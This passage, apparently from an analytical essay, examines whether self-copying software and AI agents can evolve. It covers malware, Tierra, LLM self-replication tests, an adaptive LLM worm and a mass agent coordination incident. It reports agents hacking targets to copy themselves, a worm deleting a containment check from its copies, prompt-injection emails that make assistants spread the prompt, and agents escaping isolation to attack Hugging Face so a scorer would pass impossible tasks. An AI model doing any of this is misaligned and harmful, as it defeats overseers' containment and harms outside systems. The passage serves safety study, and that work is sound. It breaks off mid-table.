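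At Schulte's average rate, if every copy carried one random change, a program would need to make about three copies to get one that worked. At half of 1 per cent, it would need 200. When copying errors are rare, brittleness does a population little harm, because most copies are perfect and the broken ones disappear. But it still slows improvement, especially when an improvement takes several changes.

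Schulte and colleagues also found that harmless changes can accumulate and turn out to be useful. They made 250 successive neutral edits to a sorting routine of fewer than 200 lines, and it still worked. In another experiment, they planted faults in 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, judging neutrality with tests that did not reveal the fault. For eight of the programs, at least one variant had repaired it. A comparable virus variant would still copy itself but happen to escape a scanner, as the altered CIH virus did. However, none of the 22 programs copied itself, so the study doesn't show how much damage self-copying code can withstand.

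Iliopoulos and colleagues proposed that malware could avoid the brittleness by taking in whole working functions from the software around it, since adding valid code is much less likely to break anything. They did not build such malware. They thought time would not be an obstacle, because computer viruses could go through about 31,500 generations in weeks, the number that bacteria in one long experiment took to evolve the ability to feed on citrate.

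That estimate is optimistic. Thirty thousand generations in three weeks means a new generation every minute, and a worm that doubled each time would have over eight billion copies after 33 generations. After that, new copies would need old ones to disappear. Tierra's reaper removed old programs, but many viruses mark the files they infect and don't infect them again, so the population fills up and stops turning over. Antivirus scanners remove some copies, and *Taking the redpill* (2011) compares the steady selection they impose to what immune systems and antibiotics do to parasites.

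In 2011, Iliopoulos and colleagues wrote that self-evolving malware had yet to appear, apart from some failed attempts. They considered it potentially disastrous and did not know whether any defence would work. But they thought evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology, and that evolving programs might share features defenders could learn to detect.

### Tierra on the internet

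Ray deliberately tried to put evolving programs on the internet. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995), he asked the owners of thousands of computers to donate spare processor time to a networked version of Tierra. He hoped for a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that followed nearly three billion years of single-celled life.

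Ray wrote that on one computer, a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copied itself quickly would always beat a more complicated one. He thought complexity would be more useful on a network. Tierra would run only when a machine's owner left it idle, so processor time would be plentiful in some places and scarce in others, and the pattern would change through the day. Programs that could find idle machines would do better. Ray imagined them migrating around the planet to stay on the night side, and spreading out to avoid overcrowding the best machines.

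Ray did not intend to steer the evolution of the wild programs. He argued that breeders can improve poor maize but could not have bred maize from algae, because they would not have thought of maize or known how to reach it. He thought that trying to guide evolution at that stage would probably hold it back. Instead, the ecosystem would produce a variety of programs, and people would watch them, capture any that did something useful, and breed those on "farms". Before selling a program, they would neuter it and switch off mutation so that it could not reproduce or evolve in use.

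Ray's safety argument again relied on the virtual machine, because the organisms could not run outside it. He compared the system to email. The people who send email are beyond anyone's control and sometimes malicious, but their messages do no harm in transit because they are only data. The software that carried the organisms between machines would not evolve. Ray also planned hard limits on how much each organism could send, and Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert, to review the project.

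The argument is sound as long as the simulator has no serious faults. Spafford had pointed out a year earlier that a text file can spread a virus if the program that opens it treats part of it as commands, so data is harmless only if no program mistakenly executes it. Feldt's aircraft brakes and the Q\*bert player both exploited simulator bugs that their makers didn't know about. Neither escaped its simulator, though, and an organism in Tierra would benefit from a fault only if it helped the organism reproduce.

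The experiment Ray ran was much smaller than the proposal. It used 150 computers, according to a press report, *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*. Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, describe the ancestor, which grew to ten "cells", or threads running at the same time. Two of these each copied half the genome. The other eight gathered data about different machines, and the organism used this data to choose where to send its offspring.

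Ray's experiment was designed to develop the organisms' sensory cells, but including them in the ancestor was not enough to preserve them. In a year of test runs, evolution always removed them, and the organisms became simpler. Then Joseph Hart, a programmer working with Ray, found bugs in the code that ran the sensory system. Faulty sensors use processor time and provide little benefit, which may be why selection removed them.

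After the repair, the results were better but modest. Ray reports in *Evolution of Complexity* that the sensory cells split into two groups that did different parts of the work, so the number of cell types rose from two to three. He called the split a first indication that the network could produce the kind of complexity he wanted. But he counted cells as different types if they executed different sets of instructions, and he warned that such differences can be trivial. He does not mention any escape. He wrote that digital evolution still had "a very limited record of accomplishments" and that nobody could tell whether it would ever come near what evolution had done in living things.

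### Decades of malware without catastrophe

Boudry calls computer viruses the "closest analogue to feral AIs". He argues that attackers and defenders have fought for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. A new virus may have the advantage for a while, but defenders catch up long before it reaches every computer. He expects a similar arms race if AI systems begin to reproduce in the wild.

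Defenders have a good record against malicious software. Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and Iliopoulos and colleagues, who had reason to stress the danger, wrote that antivirus systems had dealt with them successfully. But as far as they knew, people had engineered all of these programs. The decades of contest that Boudry cites therefore show mainly that defenders can keep up with human programmers.

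Programmers are in some ways harder to defend against than evolution. They can study a scanner, work out why it caught their last virus and change ten things at once, while random mutation has to produce each change separately by chance. Defenders who can cope with programmers might therefore find blind evolution easy to handle.

In other ways, designed malware is easier to deal with than evolving software would be. Its variants usually keep the same function, so one description of what a family does can catch all of them. Defenders could not rely on this against a population whose behaviour also varied. New versions of designed malware stop if its author is arrested or loses interest, whereas programs that evolved by themselves would keep producing new versions for as long as any copies survived.

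Boudry's precedent is therefore some reassurance about defenders' skill and speed, but we can learn little from it about replicators that do evolve, because malware has hardly evolved. Accurate copying and brittle code have limited its evolution, but neither would much hinder a worm that carried a language model capable of rewriting the worm's code.

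## Can language models reproduce with inherited variation?

Language models can copy themselves onto another computer if people tell them to and nothing on that computer stops them. They don't evolve by doing this, because each copy is identical to the original. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes language models that do evolve, but they are more than ten thousand times smaller than the smallest model that copied itself in the tests below.

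### Copying a model onto another computer

A working copy needs the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a harness, the code that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the steps towards such a copy separately, but never all of them in a row. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting them up on new hardware and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked. This count is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten more often than not.

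Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole process. They put 32 models into the same harness and told each one to replicate itself on a second machine, actually a sealed-off part of the same server. Each model had a login for that machine, access to its own files, and either 40 minutes or two hours, depending on its size. The researchers didn't tell it how to proceed, and they deliberately left some items off the list of software it needed to install. A trial succeeded if the new model and its harness were both running and the copy answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters (weights) succeeded three times.

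These were all open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A "copy" of a model that runs only on its developer's servers would stop when the developer switched them off. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), which tested two models, likewise required the copy to be separate from the original and to keep running by itself.

Pan and colleagues gave their models access to the second machine, whereas Air and colleagues, at the safety organisation Palisade Research, required theirs to gain control of it themselves. The Palisade researchers built each target with one easily exploited weakness and no defences, and the prompt told the model which computer to attack. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

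| Model | Weights it installed | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 58% | 33% |

The rise from 6 to 81 per cent reflects improvement at installing software, which is a more ordinary skill than breaking in. Claude Opus 4 already took control of the target in every run, but it usually failed afterwards, while transferring a file of about 119 gigabytes or starting the model. None of the three versions copied itself. They had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model, whose own success rate was 19 per cent. Because of refusals, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 15 per cent of all runs, compared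 with 33 per cent of the runs in which it cooperated.

The Qwen models' copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, in Canada, and it spread in sequence to prepared computers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The larger Qwen model was less reliable, and its copies succeeded in 9 per cent of runs at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. At 9 per cent, a copy would need about eleven attempts, on average, to make one new copy.

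Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He also thought a company would be very likely to notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network for every copy. Air and colleagues accept that their targets had no defences and that few internet servers have suitable processors. They reply that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models, and that each copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while a company typically takes ten days to notice an intruder.

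In October 2026, Anthropic reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models had completed the whole process in its own simplified tests, with some security steps removed (Reuters, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Reuters also reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete it. Anthropic thinks small models may be months away from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens, according to KSL, which carried the same story. Pan and colleagues had already seen a much smaller model succeed, so the size a model needs probably depends on how much of the work the test leaves to it.

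In most of these tests, people told the model to replicate. It is less clear whether models would try without being told to. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts, although success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which they also cite, reports that more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when running a computer service under pressure.

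### A worm that carries a language model

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out how to attack each computer it finds. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by repairing the weaknesses it relies on. The model is open-weight and small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

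The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 simulated computers and left it alone for seven days each time. It reached 20.4 computers on average (61.8 per cent), and the longest line of descent ran to seven generations. But every computer had at least one planted weakness, and none ran defensive software. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* noted that the study had not yet passed peer review.

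In these runs, the worm copied its harness but not its model. The researchers didn't have enough graphics processors for every copy, so all the copies used a shared pool. In a separate test, the worm also installed the model in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers had written tools that did most of the packaging and installation, because the model made too many mistakes without them.

Nobody altered the model or told the worm to improve its code, but it sometimes edited the code. The harness included a safety check meant to stop the worm from starting outside the laboratory. A fault in the check prevented new copies from running on certain systems, and on several occasions the parent found the check in the copy's code, deleted it and started the copy. Other barriers, which the worm could not reach, kept it contained.

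That edit resembles a useful mutation because it let the copy run where it otherwise couldn't. If the copy then distributed its edited code, its descendants would inherit the change. But the experiment was designed to measure how far the worm spread, not whether such edits accumulated or helped some lines outgrow others. The copies also shared the passwords they found, which helped the whole population but gave no line an advantage.

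A worm can survive a purge without evolving any resistance, as happened in one run that the researchers excluded from their results. They had accidentally left administrators' passwords in the worm's files, and it spread very quickly. After 80 hours they stopped every copy except one, which they overlooked. That copy still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again.

### Why exact copies do not evolve

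When a model copies its weights to another computer, the new file is identical to the original, byte for byte. Hintze argues that a population that reproduces only by exact copying cannot evolve, however fast it spreads.

The copies in Air and colleagues' study differed in small ways, such as the folders they used and the scripts that started them. But each agent made those choices afresh, so there is no reason to think that copies inherited these differences from their parents. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of sending its own. Such a copy would lack any change to its parent's weights.

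Hintze, of Dalarna University in Sweden and Michigan State University, tried three ways of making models reproduce imperfectly and pass on the imperfections. His paper is a single-author preprint, and no other group has repeated the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestral programs and the surrounding code, ran the experiments and helped analyse them, and Hintze reviewed its work. He has promised to publish the code when a journal accepts the paper.

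### A genome that trains its own offspring

Hintze's simplest replicator is a language model that has memorised one text, its genome. The genome is a short computer program, and it has two uses, as in von Neumann's scheme:

1. A surrounding system, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome as a program. The program builds a new, untrained language model.
2. The program trains the new model on the text of the genome until the model has memorised it.
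3. The box gives the new model the prompt "Let there be life!" and records what it writes.
4. The box treats that text as the genome of the next generation and returns to the first step.

The box supplies the processor and the sampling, much as Tierra's simulated computer supplied its processors. The box never inspects a genome, and it stops the programs from reading one another's model files, so a model can reproduce only by writing out its genome.

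Mutations arise in the third step. A language model doesn't store its text as a file does. At each position it gives every possible next byte v a score z_v, and the box picks a byte at random with probability

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w),

where the sum runs over all possible bytes. A well-trained model gives the correct byte a probability close to 1, but never exactly 1, so a wrong byte occasionally gets into the text. The next model then learns the text with the error in it.

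The first ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes and a model with about 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, which implies roughly one wrong byte in 5,400. With a genome this long, a copying accuracy of 99.9 per cent per byte would make only about one offspring in six an exact copy.

Every mutation in those three generations was lethal, usually because it broke the program. One model saved its offspring under a misspelled name that the box did not look for. To test whether harmless changes were inherited, Hintze added about a thousand bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one surviving mutant, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.". All 20 of its offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

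Hintze also asked other language models to write a genome of this kind. Five of nine leading models wrote one whose offspring also reproduced. Two of seven mid-sized open-weight models did too, and the smaller of those two has 27 billion parameters. None of the 18 models he ran on local machines succeeded.

### Selection for better copying

Variation and inheritance were now present, but selection could have little effect while nearly every mutation was fatal. Hintze therefore designed a second ancestor in which 48 comment lines set properties of the offspring, such as the size of its model and how fast it learns. A mutation in one of these lines alters the offspring slightly without breaking it. He deliberately made this ancestor a poor copier, so that only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies.

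He started a population of 100 from it and gave each organism the same budget of computation. An organism spends part of its budget on its own training, and what is left determines how many offspring it produces:

k = ⌊(B − C) / R⌋,

where B is the budget, C the cost of its training and R the fixed price of one offspring. If C exceeds B, it produces none. With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, all in trillions of calculations, the ancestor had 24 offspring. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew 100 of them at random for the next generation. There was no score for accuracy, but organisms that copied accurately put more working offspring into the pool.

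The population nearly failed at first. In the first three generations after the ancestor, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms could reproduce. By generation 16, copy fidelity had risen to 92 per cent. Two mutations account for the change. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the 48 lines. The earlier mutation made the model slightly larger, so training took more resources and a carrier had 21 offspring instead of the ancestor's 24. But 12 of the 21 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's. The later mutation made the model learn faster, and its carrier had 25 offspring, of which 21 were exact. All 88 organisms that could reproduce in the final generation had inherited both mutations.

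The size of the gain has little meaning because this was a single run from an ancestor built to leave room for improvement. The run does show that language models can meet all three conditions for evolution without a person choosing which ones reproduce.

In an earlier population, Hintze had chosen parents by how little compute they used to copy themselves. A mutant appeared with ruined settings, so it barely trained its model and used almost no compute. In generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 places for parents. But a model that has barely been trained cannot write out its genome, so none of the mutant's offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Low compute use had served as a fitness function, and it failed in the same way as Krcah's scores for jumping. Under the fixed budget, such a mutant would also have had many offspring, but they would have taken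 up places without leaving descendants.

### A task learned, and a story worn away

Hintze tested whether these replicators could adapt to a task by following a single line of descent and choosing the child with the best score at each step, which makes the experiment an example of the breeder scenario. The genome carried a string of 64 letters that controlled a simple player in a game. The player had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It couldn't always tell the two apart from a single look, so it had to remember what it had seen.

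A model that has memorised its genome rarely changes it, which would have made progress very slow. The ancestor therefore included a "self-mutator", which replaced some of the genome's 64 letters at random while training the offspring, so that the offspring never learned to predict them with certainty. About four letters changed per generation. The ancestor handled 47.5 per cent of the blocks correctly. Within eight steps the lineage had passed 77.5 per cent, the best possible score without memory. It played perfectly at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

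An ordinary program that mutated the same 64 letters without a language model improved about as fast, so the language model added nothing to the search for a good player. But it did continue to copy both itself and the player at the same time.

Text that made no difference to selection gradually decayed. One lineage carried an abridged short story, which its models copied but never used. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and many of its words, and two deletions cut it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. In the same lineage, selection for copying with fewer resources reduced resource use more than 20,000-fold. Another lineage carried 100 facts and training that enabled its models to answer questions about them. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

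Even the copying machinery drifted in the line that learned the game, because Hintze selected only for the score. An early mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and it persisted. At step 97, another mutation damaged the self-mutator, which could no longer produce three of its twelve letters. A breeder who wanted to preserve another property of such a line, like a safeguard in its code, would have to select for that too.

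### Populations that stopped mutating

Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of computation. Hintze's second method avoids this training by using the model's weights as the genome. The model still writes a program, but this program copies the parent's weights and makes small random changes to some of them. The offspring inherits the changed weights and writes its own program.

He tried four mutation rates, with 100 populations at each, and let them evolve for up to 5,000 generations on the same game. At the highest rate, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing. The model had 10,761 weights, so an offspring had about one changed weight on average. At the lowest rate, only about one offspring in 31 had any changed weights.

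None of the populations did well. The organisms that could still reproduce improved from 50 per cent of blocks to an average of 57 to 60 per cent, then stopped improving. Most of the text the weights produced was program code, so changes to the text usually broke the program. At the highest mutation rate, this damage built up faster than selection could remove it, and most of the populations died out.

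Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In nearly every organism that could reproduce, the model wrote two extra characters in the middle of the line of code that changed the weights. One of them marked the start of a comment, so the computer ignored the rest of the line and copied the weights exactly. This change arose independently in all twelve populations and spread because the organisms that had it no longer lost offspring to harmful mutations. Researchers in Lehman and colleagues' collection saw the same outcome when they let a mutation rate evolve.

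Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving no fitness to any offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations in that experiment died out.

Hintze concludes that evolution among self-copying models may limit itself, because selection favours accurate copying and a language model, unlike an organism, can copy itself perfectly. The experiment supports this for random changes to the weights of a tiny model. The self-mutator did better because it changed only the part of the genome where changes could help. Hintze leaves open whether someone could design a similar arrangement for weights.

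### Copying a real model by teaching

The earlier models had learned almost nothing except their own genome. Hintze's last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose model with 0.6 billion parameters. Such a model cannot write out everything it has learned as a genome. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which it doesn't retain as text. Repeating that training for each offspring would take on the order of 10²³ calculations.

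The parent therefore trained its offspring by generating a large amount of text, from which an untrained model of the same design learned to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. At regular intervals, the offspring also trained on the genome, a program containing instructions for the whole procedure. Qwen3-0.6B is too small to have written this program, so Hintze had first trained it to recite one.

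The offspring learned the genome quite easily. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote worked, and many were exact. It learned much less of what its parent knew. Hintze measured this on seven standard tests as

recovery = (offspring's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance).

If the parent scored 60 per cent on a test with four possible answers per question, where guessing scores 25 per cent, and the offspring scored 37 per cent, recovery would be (37 − 25) / (60 − 25), or about a third. The offspring recovered roughly that much on average after training on two billion tokens. Producing the text and training on it took about two days on a rented professional processor, which cost $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card.

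More training would help, but it is unclear from Hintze's results how much. His best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of 0.41, but a straight line, which would not level off, fits about as well. The offspring tended to keep the facts for which its parent's confidence was highest, and it matched its parent best on text similar to what the parent generated. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, as happens when other models are repeatedly trained on model-written text, but he measured only one generation.

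Evolution needs many offspring. He estimates that training 100 offspring on ten billion tokens each would occupy one consumer graphics card for about four and a half years. A company with thousands of processors could do it much faster, but that much computation would be hard to hide if the population were spreading without permission.

For now, the models capable enough to spread between computers make exact copies of themselves, while those that evolve are too small to do much else. The smallest model that wrote a working genome is 45 times the size of the one Hintze copied by teaching. He still considers tiny replicators a risk because they need so few resources. Somebody could select them for their ability to attack a particular security weakness instead of their ability to catch blocks.

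### Fine-tuning the copy

Hintze describes another method, which he did not test. A model could copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy, training it a little further on a comparatively small collection of text. The offspring would inherit this collection along with the weights, alter some of the text, and use the altered collection to fine-tune its own offspring. Copying the weights would preserve what the parent had learned, and the changes to the text would supply the variation. Each generation would require one fine-tuning run instead of full training.

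Researchers have already built models that write their own fine-tuning text, and have combined and mutated the weights of models in a population. As far as Hintze knows, nobody has built a system in which the fine-tuning text itself is inherited, varied and selected. He would call such a system "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, because offspring would inherit what their parents had acquired through training. It would still count as evolution by the three conditions used here, which allow inherited differences to come from either chance or training.

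Inherited variation may not require fine-tuning, because the weights are only part of what an AI agent passes on. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its language model fixed and evolved the code around it, and Guan and colleagues' worm edited its own code without being asked. An agent could copy its weights perfectly and still produce offspring with different tools, instructions or memories. Hintze's argument about exact copying applies to the weights, but it would apply to the whole agent only if everything else were copied exactly too.

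The pressure to stop mutating might also be weaker for such agents. In Hintze's populations, it arose because the changes were random and mostly harmful. A capable model could use some computation to test changes before passing them on, and discard the harmful ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that this works when people provide the benchmark and the computers. No experiment described here has tried it with capable models that must also find their own computers and decide which changes to keep.

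## Do interacting AI agents already form an ecology?

A set of AI systems forms an ecology if the systems affect one another and draw on a shared resource. It could evolve if something passes from one system to later ones and success at spreading decides what persists. A population can be an ecology without being able to evolve, like shops on one street that compete for customers but don't descend from one another.

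### Trading algorithms

Programs were trading against one another on stock exchanges long before language models existed. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index suddenly fell by almost 1,000 points, as *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* recounts. The data firm Nanex then searched its records and found that individual stocks often jumped or crashed within a fraction of a second.

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, working with Nanex's founder, counted sudden price moves. To qualify, a price had to move by more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten steps in one direction and none in the other. They found 18,520 such moves between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day. A journal article, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, followed in 2013.

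The sizes of events lasting longer than a second fitted a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Slower price movements follow the same pattern. The fit broke down when the team included shorter events, and they placed the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice a checkmate, so the team concluded that only machines were setting prices on shorter timescales.

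To explain the jumps, they used a model with N traders, who all watch whether each of the last m price movements was up or down. Each trader has a few strategies, or rules for what to do after each pattern, and uses the one that has done best recently. The model has 2^(m+1) different strategies, and the important quantity is the number of strategies per trader:

η = 2^(m+1) / N

When η is above 1, few traders act alike, but when it is below 1, many share a strategy and unintentionally buy or sell together. For example, 1,000 traders who look back ten movements have 2,048 strategies, and the model's formulas give a typical price swing of about 23 units. If they look back only three, they have 16 strategies, and the typical swing is between 144 and 204 units. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so the team expected many of them to share a few strategies.

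In the model, adding traders could also help steer such a market. Traders with random strategies would shrink the jumps by up to 30 per cent, and traders that oppose the most popular strategies would shrink them about tenfold. The second method requires knowing which strategies are popular.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) have a simpler explanation in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*. They studied 100 heavily traded US stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. They trace many of these to moments when few orders are waiting near the current price. If traders cancel waiting orders, a gap opens, and the next order can push the price across it. The difference between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events, and the largest jumps tended to come with small trading volumes. In 2007 and 2008, 60 per cent of the events were each set off by a single order.

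This mechanism works the same way whether people or programs cancel the orders, and it doesn't require crowding of strategies. The worst day of 2021 was 28 January, with 492 events, 444 of them in American Airlines stock. One cause was a short squeeze, in which traders who have bet on a falling price rush to buy the stock back, and this has little to do with machine speed. Henrichs and colleagues don't rule out other mechanisms, but they show that ultrafast jumps are weak evidence for a machine ecology.

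Johnson and colleagues accepted that choosing between explanations might require data on who made each trade, but even that may not be enough. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, officials who investigated a crash in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 had such data and found no single clear cause.

Trading algorithms affect one another through prices and compete for the same profitable trades, but they don't reproduce. The traders in the model only switch between strategies they already have, while in real markets people write the programs, copy them and withdraw the ones that lose money.

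### Prompts and personas

Text can also be a replicator if AI systems copy it. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this with AI assistants that read and answer email. A prompt in one email made the receiving assistant copy it into its own messages, which could then affect other assistants. Guan and colleagues' 2026 worm went further by using a language model to plan each attack.

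Such a prompt spreads only if each affected assistant affects more than one other on average, the same threshold as for self-copying programs. Suppose an affected assistant sends ten emails, a fifth of the recipients use a similar assistant, and 60 per cent of those assistants repeat the prompt. Each affected assistant then affects 1.2 others on average, so the prompt spreads. A filter that stops a quarter of the emails reduces this to 0.9, and the prompt dies out. Like the forwarded photograph, a prompt that assistants copy exactly can't evolve, and most paraphrases would probably lose whatever made the assistants repeat it.

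People can do the copying too. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas that began appearing in April 2025. Users often came to treat them as friends or romantic partners. Many users and their personas then began a project together, such as publishing "seeds", short prompts designed to produce similar personas in other people's chats. Lopez traces nearly all the personas to ChatGPT, probably to GPT-4o, though users often carried them over to other companies' models. Some users also pasted their chatbot's replies into online discussions so that two chatbots could converse.

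If a seed produces a persona, and the persona writes a new seed that its user publishes, the seeds could evolve. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that personas began a project in about 30 per cent of cases. But these cases are known because users posted about them, so the figure doesn't apply to chatbot users in general. Starting a project also doesn't mean that anyone else's chatbot took up the persona. To measure inheritance, someone would have to post several versions of a seed, count the personas each one produced, and check whether those personas wrote seeds with the same differences.

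Without such a test, we can't rule out that the personas are similar because most of them came from the same model. That model may tend to produce this kind of character in long conversations whether or not anyone pastes in a seed.

The word "parasitic" is also disputed. One reader replied to *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that users may believe they are helping sentient beings in trouble, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism. This objection matters when judging the harm to users, but a seed spreads just as well when people copy it out of kindness. *Persona Parasitology* notes that writing on the subject has been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict.

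### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents write posts, comment and vote, and people may only watch. Most agents there also do other work, such as serving as a personal assistant, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). In a screenshot in that paper, the homepage lists more than 2.8 million agents but only about 1.5 million posts, so at least 1.3 million agents had never posted, though some of them may have commented.

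It is hard to tell how much of the activity on Moltbook came from the agents themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop. But *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz titled *Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control*. Owners can also tell their agents what to post. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the site's novelty and speed raise questions about the validity of the data, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) questions whether the agents are social or only act as if they were.

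Whoever started the conversations, the accounts did influence one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. Agents also competed for votes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes.

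However, upvotes don't produce more agents, and an unpopular agent keeps running for as long as its owner wants an assistant. If anything on Moltbook evolves, it is more likely the text. A phrase or instruction that other agents repeat with small changes would have inheritance and variation, and popular versions would reach more agents that might repeat them. Vote counts show which posts were popular, but not whether later posts descended from them.

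### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR examined the records at OpenAI's invitation and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

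One agent, whose task turned out to be impossible, posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They shared discoveries, divided up work and appointed coordinators. Many had impossible tasks, and they looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in.

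Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Coordinators looked for agents with little computing budget left and urged them to volunteer for experiments. One volunteer's run ended during an experiment, and other agents then warned against repeating it.

Self-sacrifice in living things is hard to explain by natural selection, because an organism that dies for others usually leaves fewer offspring. Biologists often explain it by the benefit to relatives that carry the same genes. The ExploitGym agents had no offspring to lose, so their self-sacrifice doesn't need this explanation. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model will tend to respond to the same situation in similar ways. One OpenAI researcher also pointed out that training had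 taught the agents to collaborate in some circumstances.

Copies of a model can coordinate without evolving. OpenAI started every agent, and the agents stopped when their budgets ran out or something outside ended their runs. A large share, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. No agent gained more successors by being helpful, persuasive or good at hacking.

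Agents also did not need to inherit the habit of building message boards from one another, because the tendency was in the model. Agents had been using a board when OpenAI switched to a fresh system on 6 July, which erased their messages. New agents started the next day, and within about a day some of them had set up another board.

The conventions on the board come closer to evolution. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox that no other agent ever used. About five hours later, another agent apparently invented mailboxes independently because the main list had become too crowded, and its mailbox received messages. Later, an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox and copied the idea, and its own mailbox accumulated 124 entries. Agents also began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents had adopted signatures by 13 July, and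 a later group learned the practice from messages the earlier agents had left.

A convention like this is a replicator by the definition used here, because agents copy it and its usefulness affects how often they do. But a few days of records can't show whether useful changes built up over many rounds of copying. Agents also invented the convention repeatedly, so some of its spread was not inheritance.

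METR had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. It warns that the agents' summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If they did, a kind of selection had already acted before the test began, based on a score that people had chosen.

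### Results of the four tests

| Case | Do they affect one another? | Shared resource | What passes on? | Does spreading decide what persists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
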